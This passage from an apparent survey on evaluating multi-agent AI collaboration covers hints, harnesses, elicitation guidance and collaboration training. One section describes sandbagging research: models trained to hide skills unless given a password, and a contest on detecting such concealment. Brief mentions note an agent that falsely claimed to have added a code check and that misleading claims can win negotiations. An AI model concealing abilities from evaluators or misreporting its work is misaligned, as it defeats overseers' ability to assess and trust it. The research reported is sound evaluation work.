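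Gemini 3 Pro, running in Claude Code, succeeded on 26% of tasks. With hints about what to investigate, such as "signal flow direction", but not about what it would find, it succeeded on 52.5%. Adding a helper agent with instructions for running careful experiments raised this to 64%. Zhou and colleagues attribute 26.5 points of the original 74% failure rate to not knowing what to ask, 11.5 to poor experiments, and the remaining 36 to difficulty applying knowledge.

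These labels are too definite, as Zhou and colleagues partly acknowledge. A hint about signal flow also tells the agent that it needs to explore. A prompt saying only that some details of the game had to be discovered would measure that effect, and the difference in results between the two prompts would show the value of naming the topic. The helper might also have added more than 11.5 points if it had come before the hints. The last 36 points are simply the remainder, so they include every other cause of failure.

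The same caution applies to any experiment that adds help in stages, including one that automates half of an exchange between agents.

### Taking the hints away

A child who has learned from a hint should need fewer hints on the next problem. This is harder to test with a language model, because it returns to its original state when a new conversation starts without the guidance.

The researcher therefore has to withdraw the guidance within one continuous job. The agents could play three mazes with a plan in their prompts, then three more without it. If the record of the first three games is still there, the agents may just copy the format of their earlier messages, but deleting it would remove everything they could have learned from. A compromise is to let the agents write a short note to themselves after the third maze and keep only that note. Success would then show that they had recognised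 which part of the plan was worth keeping, though the result would apply to the model together with its memory system.

A model may copy the guidance it was given, which is a good reason to end the test with a different task. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a student who learned, through long practice, to remember long strings of digits. When the researchers switched to letters, he could again remember only about seven items. He had learned a technique for digits without improving his memory in general.

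The equivalent test for agents would give them guidance about rows and columns, then a task with a different source of confusion. For example, two agents could be asked to schedule a meeting from calendars in different time zones, with instructions that don't mention time zones. An agent that has learned only to agree on coordinates will probably propose "3 pm" without naming a time zone. One that asks which time zone its partner is using has applied the idea behind the guidance to a new case.

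That comparison also needs agents that never had the maze guidance, because some models would ask about time zones anyway. Bosma and colleagues included a group of untrained children for this reason. But those children stayed in their classroom while the others trained, so the design can't separate the effect of the hints from the effect of extra practice with the rods. A control group of agents should play the same number of mazes without hints.

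Scores can rise after hints for ordinary reasons, even when the task stays the same. In a reading experiment with students of English, *Learning Potential as a Dynamic Component of Academic Intelligence* found that average scores on the harder of two tests rose after prompts. It notes, however, that the rise may have come from students correcting particular answers or getting used to the task. None of the language model studies described here withdrew its hints and then tested transfer to a new task.

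### The same model in differently organised teams

Researchers can also keep the advice the same and change which agents see which information. If the model stays the same too, a difference in scores must come from how the team is organised, including any extra information or computing that this provides.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoBench*, did this with simulated household chores for teams of two to four agents. Some chores could be divided freely, some had to be done in a certain order, some involved sharing a single knife, and some required one agent to pass objects to another by placing them on a table. On a subset of 240 tasks, they compared three arrangements and averaged the results over four models.

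| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|
| One planner sees everything and directs all the agents | 48.0% | 0.69 |
| Each agent decides for itself and can send messages | 39.6% | 0.65 |
| Each agent decides for itself without messages | 36.7% | 0.63 |

Pooling the agents' information added 11.3 points, but exchanging messages added only 2.9. The remaining 8.4 points are similar to a collaboration gap, because the central planner has everyone's information and no partner to persuade. However, they don't measure poor communication alone. Agents that decide for themselves choose their actions simultaneously, so two can reach for the knife at once even if they have communicated well.

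The benchmark's main results, which cover 11 models and 897 tasks, all come from the arrangement with a central planner. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 84.8%. That score measures how well one model can direct several bodies, but it doesn't show that several copies of GPT-5.6 Sol would work together equally well.

The agents also chose from a menu that listed only actions relevant to the task and the current situation. Such a menu is scaffolding, even though it contains no advice. Removing the pictures of the room made little difference (42.3% without them, 40.6% with them) because the menu already named the objects that mattered.

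Chen and colleagues score coordination separately from success. For chores that agents can split up, the score is the length of a good reference schedule divided by the time the team took, capped at 1. If the reference takes 10 steps and the team takes 16, the team scores 10/16, or about 0.63. They also check whether agents break a task's rules while working on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 63.1% of tasks but stayed within the rules in only 47.2%, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 78.5% and stayed within the rules in 96.3%. The success rate alone would overstate how well Haiku coordinated and understate how well Opus did.

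### A good reviewer whose advice goes nowhere

In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran every agent on the same model, gpt-oss-120b, and tested them on 4,181 competition maths problems from the Omni-MATH collection. In a pipeline, a planner broke the problem down, an executor wrote an answer, and a reviewer could send it back. In a discussion, three equal agents worked on a shared answer and all had to approve it. After a wrong submission, the agents got feedback from an automatic grader and could try again.

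| Arrangement | Solved at first submission | Solved in the end | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 |
| One agent with further attempts | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 |
| Discussion among three | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 |

The pipeline's reviewer was more accurate. Its warnings of an error were correct 86% of the time, compared with 64% in the discussion. But useful criticism changed the pipeline's next answer only 34% of the time, compared with 94% in the discussion. The pipeline's executor received the criticism as separate advice and often kept its old answer, while in the discussion the criticism became part of the text that all the participants were working on.

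Any test of collaboration benefits from this distinction between spotting an error and acting on the warning. A researcher who measured only the reviewer would have ranked the two teams in the wrong order. But the discussion's openness also made it more likely to abandon a correct answer after a false alarm. It kept its answer in 71% of such cases, compared with 92% for the pipeline.

Yang and colleagues then required the executor to acknowledge the criticism. With this requirement, useful criticism changed the answer less often, only 17.5% of the time, and the final success rate fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. An executor can write "I have considered this" and change nothing, so an instruction to communicate may produce only the appearance of collaboration.

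Putting the criticism directly into the executor's working text raised the final success rate to 86.3%. Yang and colleagues see this as a partial repair, but useful criticism changed the answer only 22.7% of the time in this version, less often than in the original pipeline. Since the team solved slightly more problems while acting on less criticism, how often agents act on good advice evidently isn't the whole explanation, and Yang and colleagues do not call it the cause. In a smaller repeat with Gemma 3 models, the pipeline again had the more accurate reviewer and its agents again ignored more of the reviewer's advice, but the ranking of the arrangements changed.

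The discussion used nearly 13 times as many tokens as the single agent with further attempts, which makes the comparison between them much weaker. Yang and colleagues argue that this agent is a fair baseline because it can also retry. But with the discussion's token budget, one agent could solve each problem a dozen times and submit its most common answer, which might close some or all of the gap. The study doesn't include that control.

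The further attempts are also a form of help. They raised the lone agent's score from 57.4% to 78.8%, and the feedback came from a grader that had the reference answers. The first-submission scores are therefore a better measure of what the agents can do by themselves.

### What an evaluation report should state

Guidance can come from another model as well as from a person. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write scaffolding for other models. Each builder model tried its scaffold on problems with known answers, studied the mistakes and revised it. A score achieved with such a scaffold includes the builder's work, so a reader who doesn't know about the builder will credit the wrong model. The paper also tested its models with no scaffold and with one designed by people, so the results can be compared.

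The following list is a proposed minimum for reports on collaboration, drawn from the problems in the experiments above. It isn't an existing standard.

- The model and harness behind every agent, and whether the partners were copies of one model.
- The full prompts, with the goal and rules kept apart from the guidance. Advice in menus, tool descriptions and error messages counts as guidance.
- Who or what wrote the guidance, how many versions they tried, which tasks they tried them on, and the score with the first version.
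- Solo and team scores with and without the guidance, the number of tasks, and how much the scores change when someone repeats the same test.
- The tokens, turns and attempts used in each condition, and any feedback from a grader.
- Anything that software did for the agents, such as merging their code or answering their requests.
- The controls that were run, and the ones that weren't.

Most of this fits into a few sentences. A report on the invented example could read: "Two copies of the model completed 40 of 100 new tasks when they had only the goal, the rules and a way to send messages. They completed 70 when both also had a 60-word plan, which we wrote after reading 20 failed attempts at other tasks. One copy working alone completed 80 without the plan and 84 with it. All four conditions had the same token limit, and we did not test the model with other partners." This would be more useful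 than a headline saying that the model "completes 70% of collaborative tasks".

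## How hard must evaluators try before they call an ability absent?

If two agents complete 40% of tasks without guidance and 70% with a 60-word plan, they can evidently reach 70%, but a better plan might take them to 90%. A failed test likewise shows only that a model failed with a particular prompt, set of tools and number of attempts, so its score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Repeating a test with the same prompt doesn't rule out that another prompt might work at once. If a pair of agents fails 300 times in a row, its success rate with that prompt is probably below 1%, because a pair with a 1% success rate would fail that many times in a row only about 5% of the time. *Frontier Lag* (2026) credits the evaluation group Apollo Research with observing that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation.

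*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some "reasonable" prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary isn't. Evaluators can't try every reasonable prompt, so by this definition they can't fully prove that an ability is absent.

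### Five ways to raise the score

| Method | What changes | Main costs | What a gain shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | The wording of the instructions | Staff time, many test runs | The model could do the task all along, unless the new wording contains the answer |
| Worked examples | The prompt includes solved problems | Someone has to produce correct solutions | The model can do the task, or copy a pattern, after seeing good answers |
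| Repeated attempts | The model tries several times and one success counts | More computing, and a way to recognise success | The model can succeed, but perhaps not dependably |
| Better tools or harness | The software around the model | Engineering time | The model and the software can do the task together |
| Brief fine-tuning | The model's weights | Access to the weights, and usually good demonstrations | The model had the skill or learned it quickly |

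*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2025, sets out most of these methods. It compares the possible gains to those from increasing training compute five to twenty times. It also lists a method in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. In a test of collaboration, using this method would make each team member a hidden group of copies working together.

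Evaluators usually report the results of repeated attempts as "pass@k", which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that usually fails can still score well if *k* is large.

### How much the harness matters

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on questions that required web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first harness was a simple loop in which the model acted, saw the result and acted again. The second had the model write a plan before starting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

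Changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 percentage points when runs affected by a software fault are excluded, and by 14 points when they count as failures. GPT-5.5's score moved by only 6 points. The simple loop had different web tools from the other two harnesses, so harness design may not explain the whole difference. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but with the faulty runs excluded, Opus 4.7 depended on it more than the two smaller Anthropic models did.

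METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found much smaller effects. METR estimates the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. It compared its own general-purpose harnesses with those Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, which is about chance. Codex beat METR's harness for GPT-5 in only 14.5% of samples. Raising the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

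The two studies used different models and tasks, and Starace switched extended reasoning off, so their results don't contradict each other. In both, the best harness seemed to depend on the model, although METR's evidence for this is preliminary. An evaluator therefore can't assume that one good harness will get the best performance from every model. Tuning harnesses also takes time. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on harnesses for two models in an earlier project and did less work on those for other models.

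### What official guidance asks for

Example guidelines from METR (2024) divide failures into three kinds. A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks, as when a model does not use a tool it has. A "real" failure has no obvious fix. A "tradeoff" failure has a fix that helps on some tasks but hurts on others, as when careful checking uses up the token limit. The guidelines recommend that evaluators fix all spurious failures, even in the final test, but leave real ones alone after a good-faith effort to fix them on practice tasks. METR calls these recommendations reasoned guesses and had not tested whether failures fall into these groups.

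The guidelines give odd results for collaboration. They count a failure as spurious if the model waits unnecessarily for confirmation, or if it lacks advice that one piece of text, added to every prompt, would supply. Evaluators would therefore fix the failures of the claude-sonnet-4 pairs that kept asking each other to confirm a move. They might also fix those of the pairs that never agreed on coordinates, since "agree on how you describe things" is useful advice for almost any shared task. These fixes make sense for measuring the best a team could do, but not for testing whether agents establish common ground by themselves.

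The most detailed recent guidance is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. It recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should record every change and its effect. It describes tuning on the items that produce the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

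This division requires many tasks. A set of 50 would leave only 10 to 15 for the final score, and a single extra success would raise that score by 7 to 10 percentage points. The Network says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more. It does not cover tests of agents, though it expects many of the practices to apply to them. It refers readers to other documents, including a draft from the US standards agency NIST, for the additional problems that agents raise.

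The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, requiring companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched both to what potential misusers could do and to the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The institute also compared the methods developers reported using. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 scores in some tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. None of this guidance explains how to elicit abilities from two agents that have to work together.

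### Testing the methods on a skill that is known to be there

Evaluators rarely know the best a model can do, so they usually can't tell how much an elicitation method has missed. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues got around this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password, using the model's score with the password as the benchmark.

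Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On coding and mathematics problems, training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because the letter of the right answer contains much less information than a full solution.

The method worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Training on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models' scores above Llama's own, but often left them far below their scores with the password, no matter how many solutions the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which requires a way to grade answers but no demonstrations, recovered most of the coding skill. On mathematics, the locked models produced so few correct answers that there was little to reward.

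*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams to test whether evaluators can detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, some of which hid a skill, and the other had to identify which ones did. The second team classified only one model correctly using transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity, and two after it was allowed to train the models.

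Training on one correct demonstration of the test task recovered the full hidden performance in every sandbagging model, although the team ran out of time to try it on one of them during the contest. Prompting was unreliable. Training models to stop refusing requests didn't work, although it had recovered hidden skills in several earlier studies, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues in 2025. Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training material much closer to the test.

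Two other papers bear on the weaknesses found in 2024. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without human-written labels can match or exceed training with them, which would help when nobody can supply good demonstrations. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports recovering part of a hidden skill without training, by writing the beginning of the model's answer.

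Researchers had trained all these models to hide their skills. Such skills may be easier to recover than ones a model has but rarely uses, since the researchers had usually just strengthened them. The experiments are more useful as a check on the evaluator. If a procedure can't recover a skill that is known to be there, its failure to find an unknown one is very weak evidence that the skill is absent. METR's guidelines suggest this check, which would suit collaboration well. A researcher could take a model that works well with partners, train it to act like a poor partner unless it sees a password, and test which methods restore the good behaviour. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

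### Did the training reveal the skill or teach it?

One of the sandbagging models in the contest scored 13 points higher on a set of computer-security puzzles when it had its password. Training on one demonstration raised its score by about 35 points. The extra 22 points can't come from undoing the concealment, so the demonstration either taught the model something or brought out a skill that the password didn't. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration because the opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves they had seen.

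The amount of training needed is the most developed way of telling the two apart. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. Let ℓᵢ be the model's surprise at the correct answer to example *i* just before it trains on that example, measured in bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one that gives it a probability of one sixteenth has a surprise of 4. If there are *n* examples, and *L* is the average surprise that remains on new examples after training, the excess description length is

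(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *nL*.

Suppose two models start with a surprise of 4 bits per example and end at 0.5 after 100 examples. If the first model drops to 0.5 after one example, it has absorbed 4 + (99 × 0.5) − (100 × 0.5) = 3.5 bits. If the second stays at 4 for 60 examples and then drops to 0.5, it has absorbed (60 × 4) + (40 × 0.5) − (100 × 0.5) = 210 bits. Their final scores may be identical, but the first model probably only had to find out which of its existing skills to use, while the second had to learn something.

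Experiments support the distinction. *Bits That Count*, an ICML 2026 paper, finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen model weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

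Donoway and colleagues also report that teaching models a component skill first, such as multiplication, reduced the information needed for the main task by a factor of 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure reflects what a model already knows. But the result depends on the training method, and early training can be misleading because models often learn the required format before they learn anything about the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer, which is difficult for a conversation between agents because many different messages would be equally good.

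Transfer to unrelated tasks is weaker evidence of hidden skill than it may seem. Training on one task is unlikely to teach a model the solutions to unrelated problems, so improvement on those problems suggests that it could already solve them. In the contest, a model that hid its skill on many tasks improved broadly after training on one of them, but an honest, weaker model also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems after training on a single coding example. A lack of transfer doesn't prove that a skill was missing either, since a model that hid its skill on only one task showed almost no transfer.

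The honest model served as a comparison. If a weaker model that lacks the skill gets the same training and improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill or fixed something simple such as formatting. If only the stronger model improves, it probably already had some of the skill, though it may just learn faster.

A test of collaboration could combine these signs. A researcher could train gpt-4.1-mini and a weaker model on the same single conversation, in which two agents sort out their coordinates. If gpt-4.1-mini then also clarified ambiguities in tasks without coordinates, and the weaker model didn't, the researcher could reasonably conclude that gpt-4.1-mini already had most of the skill. If both models only began writing "row first", they would have learned a convention.

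### Two partners need two prompts

Eliciting a team's abilities is harder than eliciting one agent's because each partner needs a prompt. With 20 candidate prompts per agent, there are 400 combinations for a pair and 160,000 for a team of four. Testing all 400 once on each of 100 tasks would take 40,000 runs. Giving both partners the same prompt reduces the 400 combinations to 20, but it rules out giving them different instructions, such as telling one to lead and the other to follow.

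Improving one prompt at a time takes less work but can miss the best combination. Suppose a pair of agents succeeds 60% of the time when both send short messages and 90% when both send complete maps, but only 20% when one sends short messages and the other sends maps, because the agent sending short messages ignores the long ones. An evaluator who starts with short messages and changes one agent's prompt will see the success rate fall to 20% and undo the change. To find the better arrangement, the evaluator has to change both prompts together.

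The best combination for one pair may also fail with another. AISI describes current elicitation methods as "poorly transferable across models and tasks", and a team can contain several models. Brief messages worked well enough between two copies of gemini-2.5-pro but apparently not with gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Partners fine-tuned together may also learn a code that no outsider understands, as programs trained in self-play did in Hanabi.

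Evaluators should hold back some partners for the final score, as well as the tasks the Network recommends holding back. New tasks alone won't expose this problem if the partners stay the same. With six partner models, an evaluator could tune the prompt with four and report the score with the other two. CooperBench refined its prompt by studying failures, but its published results pair each model only with a copy of itself, so they don't show how well the prompt works for mixed pairs.

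### Ruling out a danger and promising good teamwork

An evaluator who wants to show that a model's copies *can't* organise a fraud together should try everything criminals could and count any success. Besides writing a protocol, criminals can choose the best pair of models, try many times and, if they have the weights, train them. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes prompting a "helpful-only" model, usually a version without trained refusals, from fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task. Prompting is more convenient because developers can use the same model for many tests, but the password experiments suggest that fine-tuning is less likely to miss an ability.

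Evaluators have to stop searching at some point. METR asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that their safety margin allows for further progress in elicitation. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score. If it succeeds easily, the first team stopped too soon. If several teams using different methods fail, and the same methods do recover skills that researchers have deliberately hidden, evaluators can reasonably treat the ability as absent for anyone with similar resources, though someone with far more might still find it.

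A company that promises reliable teamwork with strangers should test its agent with only the help it will have in use, so evaluators should not choose its partner or count only the best of several attempts. The company should also report the agent's score with its worst partner, since an average can hide one partner with whom the agent nearly always fails.

Showing that an agent collaborates reliably also takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds with at least 95% of unfamiliar partners, an evaluator would need about 59 successes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Each success has to come from a different partner, drawn from the kind the agent will meet, because 59 games with one partner would show only that the agent works well with that partner.

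## Should collaboration be expected to come with general ability?

Language models learned to translate without developers trying to teach them, because their training text contained plenty of translation. Some researchers expect models to learn to collaborate in a similar way as their general ability improves, while others think collaboration needs its own training. If developers deliberately train for it, newer models could collaborate better than older ones because of that training rather than their general ability.

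### Reasons to expect it

Much of the text used to train models shows people working together. In code reviews, email threads and forum discussions, people ask for missing details, divide up jobs and clear up misunderstandings. Davidson and colleagues describe the emergence of sophisticated abilities from training text as a defining feature of modern language models. But these records leave a lot out. Two colleagues looking at the same screen don't write down what they can both see, and a published program rarely comes with the conversation in which its developers chose the default values.

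Better reasoning should also help, because an agent that can plan a route from its own map should be able to work out that its partner can't see that map. Chirra and colleagues write that earlier failures had led researchers to expect that progress with unfamiliar partners would require new algorithms. General-purpose models in ordinary coding harnesses then overtook the specialised methods in two of the three games.

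An earlier result suggests otherwise. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a short description of a Python function and up to ten rounds to question a simulated colleague who could see the finished code. An agent succeeded if its function passed ten hidden tests. GPT-4o succeeded on 40.4% of tasks and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on 30.3%. The researchers conclude that o1-mini's gains in maths and coding did not directly produce a better strategy for collaborating. But o1-mini also did slightly worse when it had to write the function without asking questions (13.1% against 16.2%), and the two models scored almost the same on a second task, designing web pages. The comparison involves only two models, both from 2024.

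Developers have commercial reasons to want models that work well in teams. Davidson and colleagues add that the need will grow if companies switch to small, specialised models, because more problems will fall outside each model's field. Yet small distilled models were among the worst partners in the mazes. A company can also satisfy many customers with teams that use only its own model, which gives it less reason to train that model to work with unfamiliar ones.

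Finally, models have learned to do the work of scaffolding before. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes a programmer who reached the hundredth line of if-else rules and realised that the result was a hand-written multi-agent system. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, then trained a model to make the decisions that such rules encode.

### The precedent of step-by-step reasoning

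Step-by-step reasoning is the best-known case of scaffolding that models later absorbed. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to maths questions for a version of GPT-3. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set of school word problems. Anyone who had seen only the lower scores would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

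Developers later trained models to reason this way without being asked. OpenAI released o1, its first such model, in September 2024. A few months later, DeepSeek described a model it had rewarded mainly for correct final answers. The model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from about 16% to more than 70%, and it learned to write longer reasoning without seeing worked examples.

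The three-line protocol in the company game could be a similar case, a short instruction that future models won't need. If so, models' need for guidance in 2025 would be weak evidence about models a few years later. Guidance may also fail to help weaker models. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found in 2022 that examples of step-by-step reasoning helped only very large models, of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. In Hanabi, written conventions likewise helped the stronger models but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's scores.

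But step-by-step reasoning became dependable because developers trained for it. The precedent is therefore a good reason to expect that collaboration will improve if developers work on it, but not that it will improve as a by-product of general ability.

Collaboration is also harder to train. When a program marks a model's maths answer, that model produced all the reasoning behind it. A program can also mark a team's work, but the mark doesn't show which agent or message deserves the credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 84 papers, systems and benchmarks, of which 23 assigned rewards or similar signals to whole agents. Only two assigned them to individual messages, and one of those estimated what would have happened without a given message.

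Unlike the answer to a sum, the best opening message in a collaboration depends on who will read it. A model trained only with copies of itself may therefore develop conventions that other partners don't share, as happened in the card game Hanabi.

### Reasons to doubt it

In an address published in 1996, the computer scientist Barbara Grosz argued against expecting collaboration as a by-product, saying that the capabilities it requires "cannot be patched on, but must be designed in from the start". Earlier work by Grosz and Candace Sidner had treated a shared plan as more than two individual plans, since each partner also needs beliefs about the other's part. For example, each agent in the CooperBench pair that worked on Jinja had a workable plan for its own feature, but the two had different beliefs about one default value.

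Grosz was writing about systems whose designers built in each ability by hand. Language models, by contrast, have picked up many abilities that nobody listed in advance. The argument that collaboration must be designed in is therefore weaker for language models, although combining two good solo plans still doesn't produce a joint plan.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) proposed that researchers study cooperation as a subject in its own right. It divided cooperation into understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as rules and norms. General ability seems likely to help most with understanding and communication. It helps less with commitment, because a promise is credible only if the partner has some reason to rely on it. When a CooperBench agent said it had added a check but hadn't, a more capable partner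 would still have needed a way to see the code. Institutions depend even less on one model's ability, because several parties have to accept them.

The way developers train assistants may also work against teamwork. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that common training methods reward each reply by itself, so a model has little incentive to ask a question that helps several turns later. In their example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes one that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. That reply scored higher than a clarifying question when they rated both for immediate helpfulness, but lower when they rated both by how the conversation was likely to continue.

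Other habits from assistant training could hinder collaboration, such as the grok-3 agent's deference in the maze or the distrust that Khatua and colleagues suspect in CooperBench. General ability doesn't guarantee that a model will drop either habit when its partner is another agent.

More capable models aren't necessarily more willing to help, either. In the company game, o3 did far worse than the weaker o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues infer that more intelligence alone won't solve coordination and that teams of agents will need to be deliberately designed to cooperate. The general point is sound, because an agent can be good at sharing information and still not treat sharing as its job. However, o3 is a doubtful example, since its agents may have misunderstood the rules.

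### Why three studies found three trends

| Study | Models | Measure of general ability | What the agents had to do | Relation to ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | 32, from 2025 or earlier | Size, reasoning and solo results | Solve a maze in conversation | Mostly positive, with clear exceptions |
| Yadav and colleagues | 8, from 2025 or earlier | Chatbot Arena ratings | Request and share information | No clear relation (*r* = 0.16) |
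| Chirra and colleagues | Mainly 2026 models | An index of benchmark results | Write a program for unknown partners | Positive |

The correlation of 0.16 between capability and cooperation is weak evidence because it comes from only eight models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is compatible with a strong positive relation or a substantial negative one. Four of the models also came from OpenAI, and models from one company may share habits, which would make them fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence. A study would need about 29 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Yadav and colleagues' statement that "capability does not predict cooperation" fairly describes their eight models but is not established for models in general.

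The measures of ability differ too. Chatbot Arena ratings come from people who compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. A model can earn a high rating with clear, pleasant replies and still lose track of requests over 20 rounds. The index that Chirra and colleagues used combines benchmark results and is probably closer to what their task required. Some of the positive trend in their study may therefore be due only to stronger models being better at programming.

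A lack of general ability can't fully explain the weaker models' results. When the researchers asked for programs that did well with a copy of themselves, weaker models wrote some that scored higher than stronger models' programs did when paired across separate runs. The weaker models could evidently write competent players, but they had more trouble writing players that suited a partner they hadn't seen.

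The results also depend on the stated aim. When the aim was to work well with a copy, the more capable models' programs lost more with other partners, so a study that used only that aim could have reported that capable models are less compatible with others.

The sharing game also combines skill and readiness in one score. Suppose one model handles 60% of its opportunities correctly and answers 90% of requests, while a stronger one handles 95% correctly and answers 30%. If the two rates multiply, the first model scores 54% of the maximum and the second about 29%. General ability could therefore improve every model's skill and still show no relation to the combined score if readiness varied for other reasons.

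In the mazes, differences in training may hide part of a positive trend between general ability and collaboration. For example, grok-3-mini's lead over the larger grok-3 could reflect its training. Stronger models also had different difficulties from weaker ones, arguing more about strategy and how to describe the maze. This may be a good sign in agents that have not yet agreed on either.

These results don't contradict each other. To find out whether the relation really varies by task, researchers would have to give all three tasks to the same 30 or so models and use the same measure of general ability throughout.

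### Training aimed at collaboration

Several projects have trained models to collaborate, and most improved small models considerably. If collaboration came with general ability, this training would add little.

Wu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For each possible reply, they simulated the next few turns with another model playing the user, and rewarded replies that led to a good result without wasting the user's time. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best baseline. In absolute terms, the trained model scored about 2 to 4 points higher on the three tests than an untrained version prompted to ask questions. On maths problems, the original model scored 11%, the prompted one 12.5% and the trained one 16.5%.

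The results with real people are more impressive because the model had trained only with simulated users. In a study with 201 participants, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people needed by 10.4% compared with the original model. People took about 6% longer with the prompted version than with the original, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A fixed instruction to ask questions evidently didn't teach the model when a question was worth asking.

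Training only partly taught the model when to ask for clarification, and the habit of asking transferred to a new task better than the judgement about when to ask. Wu and colleagues tested a version trained on coding help on a different task, answering questions about a text, some of which were ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

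The gain was larger in *SWEET-RL*, which trained a second model, a critic, to rate each of the agent's turns. The critic could see the finished code, so it could tell whether a question was about something that mattered. Its ratings raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 22.4% to 40.4% on the programming tasks, level with GPT-4o. When the critic couldn't see the finished code, the model reached only 31.2%.

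A Llama model with nearly nine times as many parameters but no task-specific training scored 35%, so training helped more than extra size on this task. The larger model reached 45.6% after the same kind of training, so size still helped. But the test tasks came from the same source as the training tasks, and the partner was again a language model reading from the finished code, so the scores don't show how the agent would do with an unfamiliar colleague.

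*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) did test its training method with different partners. In Sotopia, a simulated social world, two agents with private goals hold a conversation, and a language model scores how far each achieved its own goal. For training, Yu and colleagues had a model read each finished conversation and credit individual remarks for progress towards the goal, building the relationship and gaining information. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 7.17 out of 10 on the hardest scenarios, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o, and the method's advantage held with five different partner models.

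Crediting the agent for relationships and information as well as for its goal raised GPT-4o's rating of it from 7.21 to 7.81, but human raters' scores rose only from 5.80 to 5.89. The goals also include winning negotiations, and Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help an agent win. A high score is evidence of social skill, but an agent could use that skill against its partner.

### Teaching a model to delegate

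Moonshot AI trained a model, the orchestrator, to create sub-agents and give them parts of a job to do at the same time, in a system called *Agent Swarm*. According to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents fixed. This avoided having to decide which agent deserved credit for the result, which is hard because the final answer can be correct despite one sub-agent's mistake, or wrong when only some of them failed.

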